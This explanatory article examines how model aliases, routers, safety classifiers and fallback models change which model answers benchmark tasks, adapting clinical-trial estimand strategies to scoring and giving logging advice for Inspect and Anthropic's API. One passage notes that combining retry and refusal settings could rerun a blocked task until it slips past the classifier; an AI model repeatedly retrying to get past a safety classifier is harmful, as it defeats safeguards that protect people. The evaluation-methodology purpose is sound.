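# What a reported AI evaluation tested when routing and fallbacks vary

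## What stands between a model's name and its answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies, academic groups and government institutes run benchmarks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out how well a model repairs software, answers science questions or could help someone do harm. The result usually appears as a number beside a name, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" or "Claude Fable 5", and most readers assume the number describes whatever has that name. Customers use these numbers to choose between products, and companies cite them when arguing that a model is safe to release.

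A model's name refers to a product built on weights, the trained numbers that make up a model before anyone adds safeguards, prompts or settings. The product also has many other components, most of them under the provider's control. The configuration is everything that determines how an answer is produced, including the weights. Two people who type the same name on the same day can reach different configurations. Sometimes the answer comes from a model other than the named model, the one under whose name the score will appear.

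### The path of a request

When an evaluator sends a benchmark question to a model by name, that name may be an alias, which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. A snapshot is a fixed version of the model's weights, saved at a given date or stage of training. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, then the quick-answering model in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The technology news site The Decoder reported that developers could reach the Instant model under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", so a program that used this name before and after an update would have queried two different models, even if its code hadn't changed. ChatGPT's menu also had an entry called "Latest". When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had picked that entry to the new model, while those who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model, according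 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's question, can change results that seem to come from the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports some regressions in how the model responded when users talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed them by rewriting the system prompt of its chat site. An evaluator who uses the API, which connects the model to other people's software, supplies a different system prompt and may well still find the regressions.

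A safety classifier, separate from the model, then checks the request. It flags requests or outputs in risky areas and can block or redirect them. On the Fable models, the checks cover all the text that enters the model, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A web page the model fetches during a harmless benchmark task can therefore set off the classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is still producing it.

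If the product has a router, the router chooses which model answers each request. The chosen model has a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation it uses before answering. Effort affects results enough that OpenAI now plots them as a curve across several effort levels. The effort setting can also change which model answers. With GPT-6 selected in ChatGPT, every level from Instant to Extra High uses GPT-6 Sol, while the top level, Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra.

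The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it tasks and collects its answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game with a harness that supplied only screenshots. Comparing these results without accounting for the harness would understate the gap between the models. In other cases, a harness that gives a model more help makes the model look more capable than it is.

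Last, there may be a fallback, which sends a request to a second model after the first is blocked, refuses or fails. The evaluator can then receive an answer from a model they didn't request.

### How a router chooses

The simplest routing rule chooses between two models, a strong expensive one and a weak cheap one. In *RouteLLM* (2024), a trained predictor estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a question. The router sends the question to the strong model if that probability is at least a threshold α, and to the weak model otherwise. Raising α saves money by sending more questions to the weak model. The predictor learns from human preference data (which of two answers people liked better), so it also misses whatever those people failed to notice.

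*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) treats the case of many models. The router estimates the loss (roughly, the chance of a bad answer) that each model would incur on the question, adds the model's cost multiplied by a weight λ, and picks the model with the lowest total. With two models this comes back to a threshold: the strong model gets the question when

estimated loss of weak − estimated loss of strong > λ × (cost of strong − cost of weak).

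For example, the weak model might have an estimated 30% chance of failing on a question and the strong model 10%, with costs of 1 and 5 units. At λ = 0.04, the strong model answers because its predicted advantage of 0.20 exceeds the threshold of 0.16. At λ = 0.06, the threshold rises to 0.24 and the weak model answers. The provider has changed which model answers the same question by putting a higher price on computation, without changing either model.

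The threshold also helps determine what share of traffic reaches the strong model, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes when restating the rule, but that share depends on the questions too. At the same α, the strong model will probably receive a larger share of the questions in a benchmark full of hard problems than in ordinary chat.

Some routers pick a model at random, without using the question. If the budget lies between the costs of two models, the router can set the probabilities so that the average cost matches the budget. With costs of 1 and 5 and a budget of 2, the cheaper model answers three quarters of the time. *Universal Model Routing* notes that this crude method is often a strong baseline. It is awkward for evaluators, though, because two runs (each one attempt at one benchmark task) can reach different models by chance alone.

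### Safety fallbacks, quotas and outages

A safety fallback also swaps one model for another. Whereas a cost router is meant to send hard questions to the stronger model, a safety fallback usually sends flagged questions to a weaker one, because the provider does not want the stronger model's skill available for them. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the swaps will therefore cluster on the tasks where the two models differ most, so they cannot be treated as random noise.

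During an outage, failover sends requests to another model because the first is down or overloaded, regardless of their content. Anthropic keeps this separate from safety fallback on its API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, and the API returns rate limits, overloads and server errors to the developer as errors. Load can still affect the result indirectly, because the API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded. Whether a flagged question gets an answer may therefore depend on how busy the fallback model is.

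OpenAI uses "fallback" differently, for the smaller model that ChatGPT users get after they use up an allowance. In July 2026 that model was GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which OpenAI left out of the model menu because it served only this purpose. An evaluator who types a few hundred questions into a chat window could end up using it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards block a prompt, users get an easy way to retry on a less capable model, but they choose whether to switch.

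### Who controls the variation

Some of this variation comes from settings the evaluator chooses: the exact model name, the reasoning effort, the harness, the tools and, on the API, the system prompt. The evaluator can hold these fixed and record them.

The provider controls routing, classifier decisions, fallbacks and quota switches for each request. The evaluator can sometimes turn one of them off, but otherwise can only log what happened, if the product reveals it. These choices may differ between tasks in a single benchmark, so the final percentage can average results from several models.

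Over time, the provider also points an alias at a new snapshot, rewrites a system prompt, retunes a classifier or changes what a setting means. For example, on January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking, its reasoning model, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also lowered the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Anyone who ran a benchmark at "Extended" during those 25 days got less computation than an evaluator who chose the same setting in December. The evaluator picks the reasoning effort, but the provider defines what that setting means, so a report that gives only the label is incomplete.

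### GPT-5 and its router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a system made up of a fast model, a slower model for deeper reasoning, and a router that chose between them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the model family, says the router considered the type of conversation, the expected complexity, the need for tools, and any intention the user stated explicitly. It also says OpenAI's presentation "deliberately makes the definition of model unclear". Whether or not that was deliberate, a "GPT-5" score from ChatGPT's automatic mode described a blend of two models, in proportions that depended on the router.

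OpenAI has since removed most of that router. Soon after the launch, it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT switched people who chose Thinking to a smaller model, "GPT-5 Thinking mini", after 3,000 messages in a week, so their choice did not fully determine which model answered. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for the Free and Go plans, whose users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by WIRED, pointed instead to users' expectation that faster means better. It put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

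In March 2026 OpenAI moved the automatic mode into a configuration menu for paying users. In August a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began giving Plus and Pro users both their instant and their deeper answers, so they were now choosing a level of effort rather than a different model. OpenAI retired the automatic mode for those plans on September 14. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes, and ChatGPT Business keeps a setting that allows extra thinking when a user has selected Instant.

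### Two versions of GPT-5.6

That August change created a different ambiguity, because two versions of the same model now shared a name. OpenAI had introduced the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest. On August 6 it put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the update, distinguishes the versions by month.

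OpenAI tuned the August Sol for everyday conversation, and *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says it is used only in the Chat part of ChatGPT. If so, a benchmark run on "GPT-5.6 Sol" through Codex or the API in late August would have tested a model that people chatting with "GPT-5.6 Sol" no longer used.

On HealthBench Professional, which tests usefulness and safety in clinicians' work, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 60.5 points in July and 54.0 in August, with the same adjustment for answer length. Luna's score fell from 55.7 to 44.1. The drops could come from the new snapshot, a lower reasoning effort, or both, so they don't show that the update made the models worse at medicine. The August table compares them with OpenAI's Instant models, which suggests a low reasoning effort, but the column headings in both tables give only model names, without effort levels.

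Even within the August document, one name covers several configurations. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most usage happens there, and its capability tests at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. The safety and capability scores therefore describe the model at opposite ends of its reasoning range. The tests for disallowed content also left out the system-level safeguards used in production. On sexual content, the August Sol scored 0.914, against 0.970 for its predecessor, and OpenAI responded by pointing to an additional filter in ChatGPT that the test had not included.

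### One set of weights, two names

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are the reverse case, because they have different names but the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, with safeguards lifted in some areas. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor ("distillation"), and the development of frontier AI models. The classifier for frontier AI development replaced an initial design two days after launch. When a classifier flagged a Fable request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, so Fable 5's published scores resemble Opus 4.8's wherever the classifiers trigger.

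Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, but that figure describes ordinary use. A benchmark on software exploits consists almost entirely of requests that the classifiers are designed to catch, so its fallback rate could be many times higher. For its own cyber tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to another model, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but a flagged question can get an answer from Mythos 5, an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer, depending on the model name and mode used.

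What happens to a flagged request also depends on the product. At launch, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically passed the request to Opus and notified the user. The API blocked it and returned a reason, unless the developer had opted in to a fallback. In what the *System Card* called "some Claude interfaces", fallback was the default and nobody could configure it. Anthropic has since simplified this, though the API is still the exception. The company's current help page lists Claude Code, its coding tool, among the products that behave like the apps, and users can turn the switching off.

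Several details of the handover matter for a benchmark made of long tasks:

- In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. On the API, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that allow fallback go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, though Anthropic does not guarantee it. One flagged step early in a run can thus decide which model does the rest.
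- A classifier can interrupt an answer halfway. If the API is streaming the text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the partial answer, and the finished text has two authors. Without streaming, the fallback model starts afresh.
- The destination now varies by topic. Flagged biology and AI-development requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback, although at launch Anthropic sent suspected distillation to Opus 4.8.
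- Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, 2026 on its own platforms, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so for a time "Fable 5" could have different safeguards depending on where a customer rented it.

Fable is no longer the only model that routes some requests to another model. Opus 5.5 routes some biology requests to Opus 5, and both route certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

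In all these cases, the evaluator tested something the provider offered to customers. But in April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released for download was a different model, and it ranked far lower once LMArena added it.

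Meta's entry used a name misleadingly, but most of the variation described here comes from ordinary engineering done to save money, limit misuse or improve a product between releases. In either case, someone reading a score published under a model's name has to work out what the evaluator tested.

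## Deciding what the score is meant to measure

Medical researchers have had a version of this problem for decades. A patient in a drug trial may stop taking the drug, add another medicine, or switch to the comparison group's drug, and the researchers then have to decide how to count that patient's result. The standard guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, and AI evaluators can borrow much of it.

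### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

ICH's 1998 guideline, *Statistical principles for clinical trials* (E9), favours intention-to-treat analysis in trials that try to show a new drug is better. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, then analyse everyone in their assigned group, whatever they went on to take. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and keeping everyone in the analysis keeps them alike. The result also tends to resemble what happens in later medical practice, where patients skip doses too.

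A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the plan closely enough, for instance by completing a minimum amount of treatment. It may show a drug at its best, but ICH warns that the bias can be severe, because following the plan may depend on both the treatment and the outcome. If the sickest patients stop taking a drug, the analysis will exclude them and make the drug look more effective than it is.

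Some evaluators score every task, whichever model answered, which is close to an intention-to-treat analysis. Others drop the tasks that had a fallback and average the rest, which is a per-protocol analysis. Dropping those tasks biases the score, as it would in a clinical trial, because a classifier doesn't flag tasks at random.

### The estimand and its five attributes

Intention-to-treat does not always answer the question that doctors and regulators care about most, so in 2019 ICH added a supplement to E9, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, or E9(R1). In it, ICH asks researchers to define an estimand before they choose an analysis. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and its definition includes how to treat disrupting events. For a benchmark, it might be the share of 500 tasks that a product completes at the first attempt,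 counting answers from its fallback model.

Intercurrent events are things that happen after a study or run begins and change what the result means. In a trial, a patient might stop the drug, take extra medication or die. In an AI evaluation, the obvious cases are refusals and fallbacks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) adds others for AI agents, such as loading a skill (a reusable set of instructions) and then ignoring it, or running out of steps.

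An estimand has five attributes, each with a counterpart in AI evaluation:

- The treatment becomes the configuration. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, notes that a leaderboard row scores a whole configuration, so a claim about the model alone needs tests of several models in several harnesses. On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, OpenAI's o4-mini scored anywhere from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the test.
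- The population becomes the set of tasks, along with whatever wider kind of work they are supposed to represent. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give the example of a test of following format instructions. Llama 2 7b beat Mistral 7b by 88% to 80% on easy questions and lost by 36% to 45% on hard ones, so the mix of questions decides which model ranks first.
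- The variable is what the evaluator records for each run, such as a pass, a partial score or a harmful action. It includes the rule for awkward answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing only the default verdict for unreadable answers moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on identical outputs.
- The handling of intercurrent events says what happens to the score when, for example, a second model answers.
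- The summary measure turns the individual results into one number. In Huang's analysis of tau2-bench, counting a task as passed if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt.

An evaluator has to write down how intercurrent events are handled, though statisticians disagree about whether this handling is a fifth attribute of the estimand. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) includes it as one. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) counts only four attributes in ICH's text and treats the handling separately.

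The more useful part of their criticism is about the order of work. ICH's framework starts from a list of intercurrent events, whereas Hernán and colleagues would first describe the treatment strategy in full, including what should happen when things go wrong. If the plan tells patients to stop the drug when they have serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed the plan, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not.

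The ICH addendum lets researchers define a treatment as drug A plus background therapy B, "dosed as required", so that a change in B's dose no longer counts as an intercurrent event. An evaluator could likewise define the configuration as "Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged cybersecurity requests". Fallback would then be an ordinary part of what is tested.

### One benchmark, several scores

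Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks. On 20 of them, a safety classifier flags the request and a fallback model answers. The named model passes 72 of the other 80, and the fallback model passes 10 of the 20. With the safeguards off, the named model would pass 15 of those 20. ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and they give these scores:

| Strategy | What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Score |
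|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Every answer, whichever model gave it | (72 + 10) / 100 | 82% |
| Composite | A refusal or fallback as a failure | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Hypothetical | The named model's answers as if the safeguards were off | (72 + 15) / 100 | 87% |
| While on treatment | The named model's work up to the handoff | Needs partial credit | None yet |
| Principal stratum | Only tasks that would not trigger a fallback | 72 / 80 | 90% |

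The treatment policy strategy applies the intention-to-treat principle to the estimand. A trial uses the patient's final measurement whether or not the patient took extra medication. Similarly, an evaluator counts a pass whichever model produced it, so the 82% describes the product. The strategy needs an outcome to count, so ICH rules it out when a patient's death makes the measurement impossible. A request that the API blocks leaves no answer to mark, so the evaluator has to specify how to score it.

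The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A task that ends in a refusal or fallback counts as failed, just as a patient who stops treatment because of toxicity counts as a treatment failure. The score is then 72%, the share of tasks that the named model completed itself with its safeguards on. ICH's main concern with this strategy is interpretation, because the penalty should reflect a real lack of benefit. "Failure" is an odd description of 10 of the 20 flagged tasks, because the user received a correct answer from the fallback model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, where refusing may be the right response, the evaluator would have to count a refusal as a success.

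For a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what the outcome would have been if the event had not occurred, and they need to specify why it would not have occurred. ICH warns about the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. "Without fallback" is just as ambiguous. The score is 72% if the classifier still blocks requests and no second model answers them, but 87% if the evaluator turns the classifier off. Even with the classifier off, the model may refuse some requests because of its training.

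While-on-treatment strategies use only what happened before the event. ICH's example is a drug that eases symptoms in people with a terminal illness, where researchers can judge the symptoms up to the time of death. For a long agent task, the evaluator would credit the named model with its work up to the handoff. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't allow partial credit, so a model that had completed six of ten steps would get zero, and the score would fall to 72%, the same as under the composite strategy. With marks for each step, the model would get 0.6 for that task, but the eight tasks that the named model failed without any fallback would need partial marks too.

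Hernán and colleagues object that this strategy is a rule for using data and does not define the quantity of interest. In a benchmark, a model with the same ability would get more credit if the classifier fired late than if it fired early. The strategy makes more sense for measuring harm. ICH mentions the risk of an adverse reaction while a patient is taking a drug, and an evaluator could similarly count how often the named model took an unsafe action while it was still in control.

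### Why the 90% is fragile

A principal stratum is a group of patients defined by what would happen to them under each treatment, such as those who could tolerate the drug if they received it. In the benchmark, the relevant group is the tasks that would not trigger a fallback. Scoring only these tasks gives the highest score because it leaves out the flagged tasks, which are harder for the named model. With safeguards off, the model would pass 75% of the flagged tasks and 90% of the others.

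The 90% also depends on the same 20 tasks triggering the fallback every time. Zhang points out that an agent's runs are random, so whether a fallback triggers may not be a stable property of the task. Suppose that 60 tasks never trigger a fallback and the other 40 trigger it half the time. A single pass through the benchmark still gives about 20 fallbacks. If the named model passes 57 of the 60 tasks that never trigger a fallback, and 15 of the 20 runs on the other tasks in which it produced every response, the log again shows 72 passes out of 80. But the score on tasks that never trigger a fallback is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

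In that example, the classifier fires independently of whether the model is about to succeed. In Zhang's counterexample, tool use depends on success. Every run of an agent has a 50% chance of success, a tool has no effect, and the agent happens to call the tool only in runs that succeed. Comparing those runs with independent runs without the tool would show a 50-point benefit from a useless tool. A safety classifier could create the opposite error. If it fired whenever a model was close to a working exploit, the untouched runs would contain the model's failures but not its successes.

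Evaluators who drop refusals face the same problem. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models as graders, one model refused a quarter of the items in one task while another refused none of them. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a model answered. Averaging only the answered items would therefore compare models on different sets of questions that the evaluator didn't choose.

Per-protocol analysis is often an attempt to approximate the principal stratum, but ICH says that the patients who followed the protocol do not make up any principal stratum. Hernán and colleagues explain that the per-protocol effect is the effect if everybody had followed the protocol, and that analyzing only those who did follow it generally fails to estimate that effect. In the 100-task example, if the protocol requires the named model to answer everything, the per-protocol score is 87%, but scoring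 only the runs that followed it gives 90%. If the protocol allows fallback, all 100 runs followed it and the score is 82%.

An evaluator can use different strategies for different events. A sensible plan might count fallback answers as they stand, treat refusals as failures and give no credit to runs that exceed the time limit. ICH asks researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial. Deciding early matters here too, because a company that chose its strategies after seeing the log could publish anything from 72% to 90% and call it the model's success rate.

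### Fallbacks and mistakes

A protocol deviation is a departure from the plan written before the study. ICH E9's examples include errors in treatment assignment, and the closest AI equivalent is calling the wrong snapshot. If the evaluator meant to test the July snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol but called the August one, the remedy is to rerun the tasks on the July snapshot. A fallback that works as designed is instead an intercurrent event, and rerunning a task until no fallback occurs would hide part of how the product behaves.

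ICH notes that protocol deviations and intercurrent events can each occur without the other. A patient who comes to an appointment outside the scheduled window has deviated from the protocol, perhaps without any intercurrent event, while a patient who dies has had an intercurrent event without deviating from the protocol.

The evaluator may not be able to tell from the answers why the model changed. If Opus 4.8 answers a question addressed to Fable 5, a classifier may have flagged the question, or someone may have left the old model's name in a script. A legitimate fallback can also be followed by a deviation from the plan. Anthropic's apps keep a conversation on Opus after a switch, so an evaluator who puts two tasks in one conversation may get an Opus answer to a harmless second task. If the plan called for a new conversation for each task, that second answer results from a deviation. The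 evaluator therefore needs to record why the model changed as well as when.

When a model alias is updated to point to a new snapshot, how to treat the new snapshot's answers depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the score is meant to describe the original snapshot, those answers are deviations. If it is meant to describe whatever customers get under that alias over a month, they belong in the score.

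Server errors are harder to classify. ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data, which is data that researchers wanted but failed to collect. Zhang counts infrastructure failures as intercurrent events for agents. The better choice probably depends on whose infrastructure failed. If the evaluator's own machine crashed, rerunning the task does no harm. If the provider's service often fails on long tasks, a buyer would want the score to include those failures.

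### Which score for whom

A buyer should usually prefer the treatment policy score, 82% in the example, because the customer pays for the whole service and will receive the fallback model's answers too. Thomas Permutt, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration writing in a personal capacity, makes the same case for medicine in *The Per Protocol Principle* (2025). Permutt notes that noncompliance happens in real life as well as in trials, so doctors and those who pay for drugs should consider everyone who gets the drug. Zhang similarly separates the effect of deploying a package, with all its overheads, from the effect of one component.

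The best score for a buyer depends on what they're buying. Someone using Fable 5 through the API without opting in to fallback gets nothing when the classifier flags a request, so 72% is the better guide. For a company that never works on cybersecurity or biology, 90% may be the better guide. But the company would do better to choose the relevant topics before the test than to discard flagged runs afterwards, because the classifier may also flag some of its harmless tasks.

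The hypothetical score of 87% is more useful to a researcher tracking capability, who wants to know what the weights can do, because a product score can change when the weights don't. Suppose the provider loosens its classifier so that only 10 of the 20 tasks trigger a fallback. If the named model passes 8 of the 10 tasks it now handles, and the fallback model passes 5 of the other 10, the product score rises from 82% to 85%. On a chart of AI progress, those three points would look like an improvement in the model, while the safeguards-off score would stay at 87%.

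The usual objection to hypothetical strategies, that the imagined situation could never occur, is weaker here because providers can run a model without its classifiers, as Anthropic already does in some areas with Mythos 5. In drug trials, by contrast, ICH sees limited interest in how patients would have done if they had continued a drug despite a serious reaction, and Hernán and colleagues add that researchers cannot estimate such effects under reasonable assumptions.

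Regulators may need two of these scores. If the 100 tasks measured help with cyberattacks, the 87% would show what someone could do after getting past the classifier or stealing the weights. That is the number to compare with a danger threshold, because the threshold is supposed to protect people when safeguards fail. The 82% would show what an ordinary user can get today. The safeguards would prevent only five of the 87 successful attacks, because the fallback model is also quite capable. The 72% composite score would badly mislead a regulator because it counts every fallback as a failure, including the 10 in which the user got working help with an attack.

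Drug regulators have a practical reason to fall back on the treatment policy strategy because it often needs fewer assumptions. When researchers cannot reliably estimate a more relevant quantity, ICH suggests using the treatment policy estimate and also presenting the estimate of the more relevant quantity, with its limitations. An AI regulator without access to a safeguards-off version would be in that position.

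ICH is more cautious about treatment policy when a company wants to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If patients in both groups switch to other medicines, the groups can have similar results for reasons unrelated to the two drugs being compared. A developer who argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an existing one faces the same problem. Suppose the existing model passes 68 of the 80 unflagged tasks and, with safeguards off, 9 of the 20 flagged ones, and both products use the same classifier and fallback model. With safeguards off, the new model scores 87% and the existing one 77%. With them on, the scores are 82% and 78%, so the shared fallback shrinks the difference from 10 percentage points to 4.

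### Where the comparison with trials fails

Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random because each patient usually receives only one treatment and the groups have to be comparable. Most benchmarks have no random assignment because they give every configuration the same tasks, so an intention-to-treat analysis has no assigned groups to preserve. In benchmarking, the term "intention-to-treat" is mainly useful as a warning against selecting runs based on what happened during them.

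Most randomised trials of AI study people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that give some participants access to AI and measure the effect on their work. Intention-to-treat has its ordinary meaning there, so a participant who never opens the chatbot still counts in the group that had access.

Researchers can also randomise events within an agent's run. In an example from *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), a customer-service agent proposes to cancel an order, and the system may review the proposal before carrying it out. Assigning the review at random lets researchers estimate its effect. A provider could do the same with fallbacks by sending a random half of flagged steps to the second model and letting the named model continue with the others. An outside evaluator normally can't control which model handles a flagged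 step.

An evaluator can also rerun a benchmark task from the start under a different configuration, which isn't possible with a patient. If a patient took rescue medication, researchers have to infer what would have happened without it. An evaluator with the right access can turn the classifier off and observe the result. Zhang notes that running both configurations on the same tasks is enough to identify the overall effect of switching between them. Without that access, the evaluator also has to infer the effect and make the assumptions that this requires.

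Reruns still vary by chance, which matters for claims about individual tasks. In Zhang's example, two identical configurations each have a 50% chance of passing each task, and the evaluator runs each configuration three times per task. The first will appear worse than the second on about 34% of tasks. Adding more tasks only makes this wrong figure more stable. To find out which tasks a fallback harmed, the evaluator needs many more runs of each task.

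The biggest difference from a drug trial is that the "non-compliance" in an AI evaluation is part of the product. A drug manufacturer can't choose which patients stop taking the drug, but an AI provider chooses which requests trigger a fallback and which model receives them, and it can change both after the evaluation. The provider may also publish the score. A treatment policy score of 82% therefore reflects the classifier settings on the day of the test as much as it reflects either of the models that answered.

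## Recording which model answered

An evaluator has to identify fallback answers before deciding how to score them. It is rarely possible to tell from an answer's text which model wrote it, and the provider's records may be unavailable later. The evaluator should therefore save each response, while the benchmark is running, with the names of the model that the harness requested and the model that answered.

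### Settings to fix before the run

The evaluator should request a fixed snapshot wherever the provider offers one. The model behind an alias can change over time, and it can also differ between two customers on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind an alias for its cybersecurity models depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer. If only an alias is available, the evaluator can at least save the model name returned with each response, which may be more specific than the name in the request.

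Fallback also has to be turned on explicitly in each request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's developers, explains that Anthropic's API has no switch that turns it on for a whole account or session. Code that retries a step or continues after a tool call often builds its own requests and can leave the setting out, so a single run might get a fallback answer at one step and a refusal at the next. A request can also give the fallback model its own settings. For example, it can turn off thinking for Opus 4.8 or give it a higher limit on answer length than Fable 5. The evaluator should save those settings as part of the configuration.

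It helps to run a few tasks first, including one that will probably trigger the classifier. If the log doesn't record the switch, the evaluator can fix the problem before paying for the full benchmark.

### Refusals and fallbacks in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect handles Claude models, an example of how much depends on a default setting.

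By default, Inspect does not request a fallback. When a safety classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response with a refusal as the stop reason, and Inspect treats it like any other output. An agent running in Inspect's standard loop, `react()`, then stops, and the run is scored. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". In the invented benchmark of 100 tasks, an evaluator who kept this default would get 72% and would have used the composite strategy without choosing it.

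Unrecorded refusals can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes a test of practical knowledge for making biological weapons. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused to answer or deliberately limited its answer on 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI attributed an apparent dip in the Thinking model's performance to this difference. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the Thinking model knew less biology.

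Two Inspect options change what happens after a block. With `fallback_models`, the evaluator lists up to three other models for the API to try in order. With `fail_on_refusal`, Inspect raises an error that includes the model, its role in the evaluation and the refusal category, such as "cyber" or "bio".

| Setting | After a classifier blocks a request | What the evaluator has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
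| Default | The `react()` agent stops | Usually a score of zero, with any refusal category stored in the response |
| `fallback_models` | Another model tries the request | An answer and both model names, but no refusal category |
| `fail_on_refusal` | The run ends in an error | A visible refusal and any category |
| Both | Another model tries, and the run ends in an error only if every model declines | Either of the two results above |

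With `fail_on_refusal` set, the first refusal would stop the entire evaluation under Inspect's usual error handling, so the evaluator should add `--no-fail-on-error` to record the failed run and continue. Inspect's `retry_on_error` setting treats a refusal like any other error, so combining it with `fail_on_refusal` could rerun a blocked task until it passed the classifier. Retries also depend on the agent, since `deepagent()` retries a refused step three times by default and `react()` doesn't retry.

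When a fallback succeeds, Inspect stores the serving model as the response's `model`. A separate `fallback` record contains the requested model, the serving model, the number of requests that the fallback served and the provider's diagnostic details. Inspect totals these records for each run, which it calls a "sample", in a field named `model_fallbacks`. An evaluator can use that total to mark every run in which a fallback model served a request. Only runs with no fallbacks are candidates for the label "untouched run".

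The list of permitted fallback models is also worth saving. UK AISI gives Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic publishes the list through its API under `allowed_fallback_models`, so a script can store a copy at the start of each evaluation.

### Gaps in the log

When a fallback serves the request, Anthropic's API doesn't report the refusal category for the first model's blocked attempt. An evaluator could then know that Opus 4.8 answered 20 tasks without knowing how many of them the cyber classifier had flagged. To keep the category, the evaluator can leave the API's fallback off and have the harness do the retry. The harness then receives the refusal with its category and can save it before sending the request to the second model. Some refusals still have no category. Bricken and colleagues advise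 treating these as generic refusals, so the evaluator should log them as "unknown" instead of guessing.

In long conversations, counting handoff markers can understate how often the fallback model answered. Anthropic puts a marker in the response where one model hands over to another, but not in later turns that the API sends straight to the fallback model. If a classifier flags step 6 of a 40-step run and Opus answers everything from there, a script that counts markers would find one fallback, although Opus produced 35 of the 40 responses. Inspect counts all 35 and records an empty chain of handoffs for the 34 that went straight to Opus.

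For scripts that call the API directly, Bricken and colleagues recommend checking `usage.iterations`, which lists every attempt with its model and token counts. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) This list is the best evidence when Opus finishes an answer that Fable 5 began, because the `model` field then contains only Opus's name. The token counts show roughly how much each model wrote.

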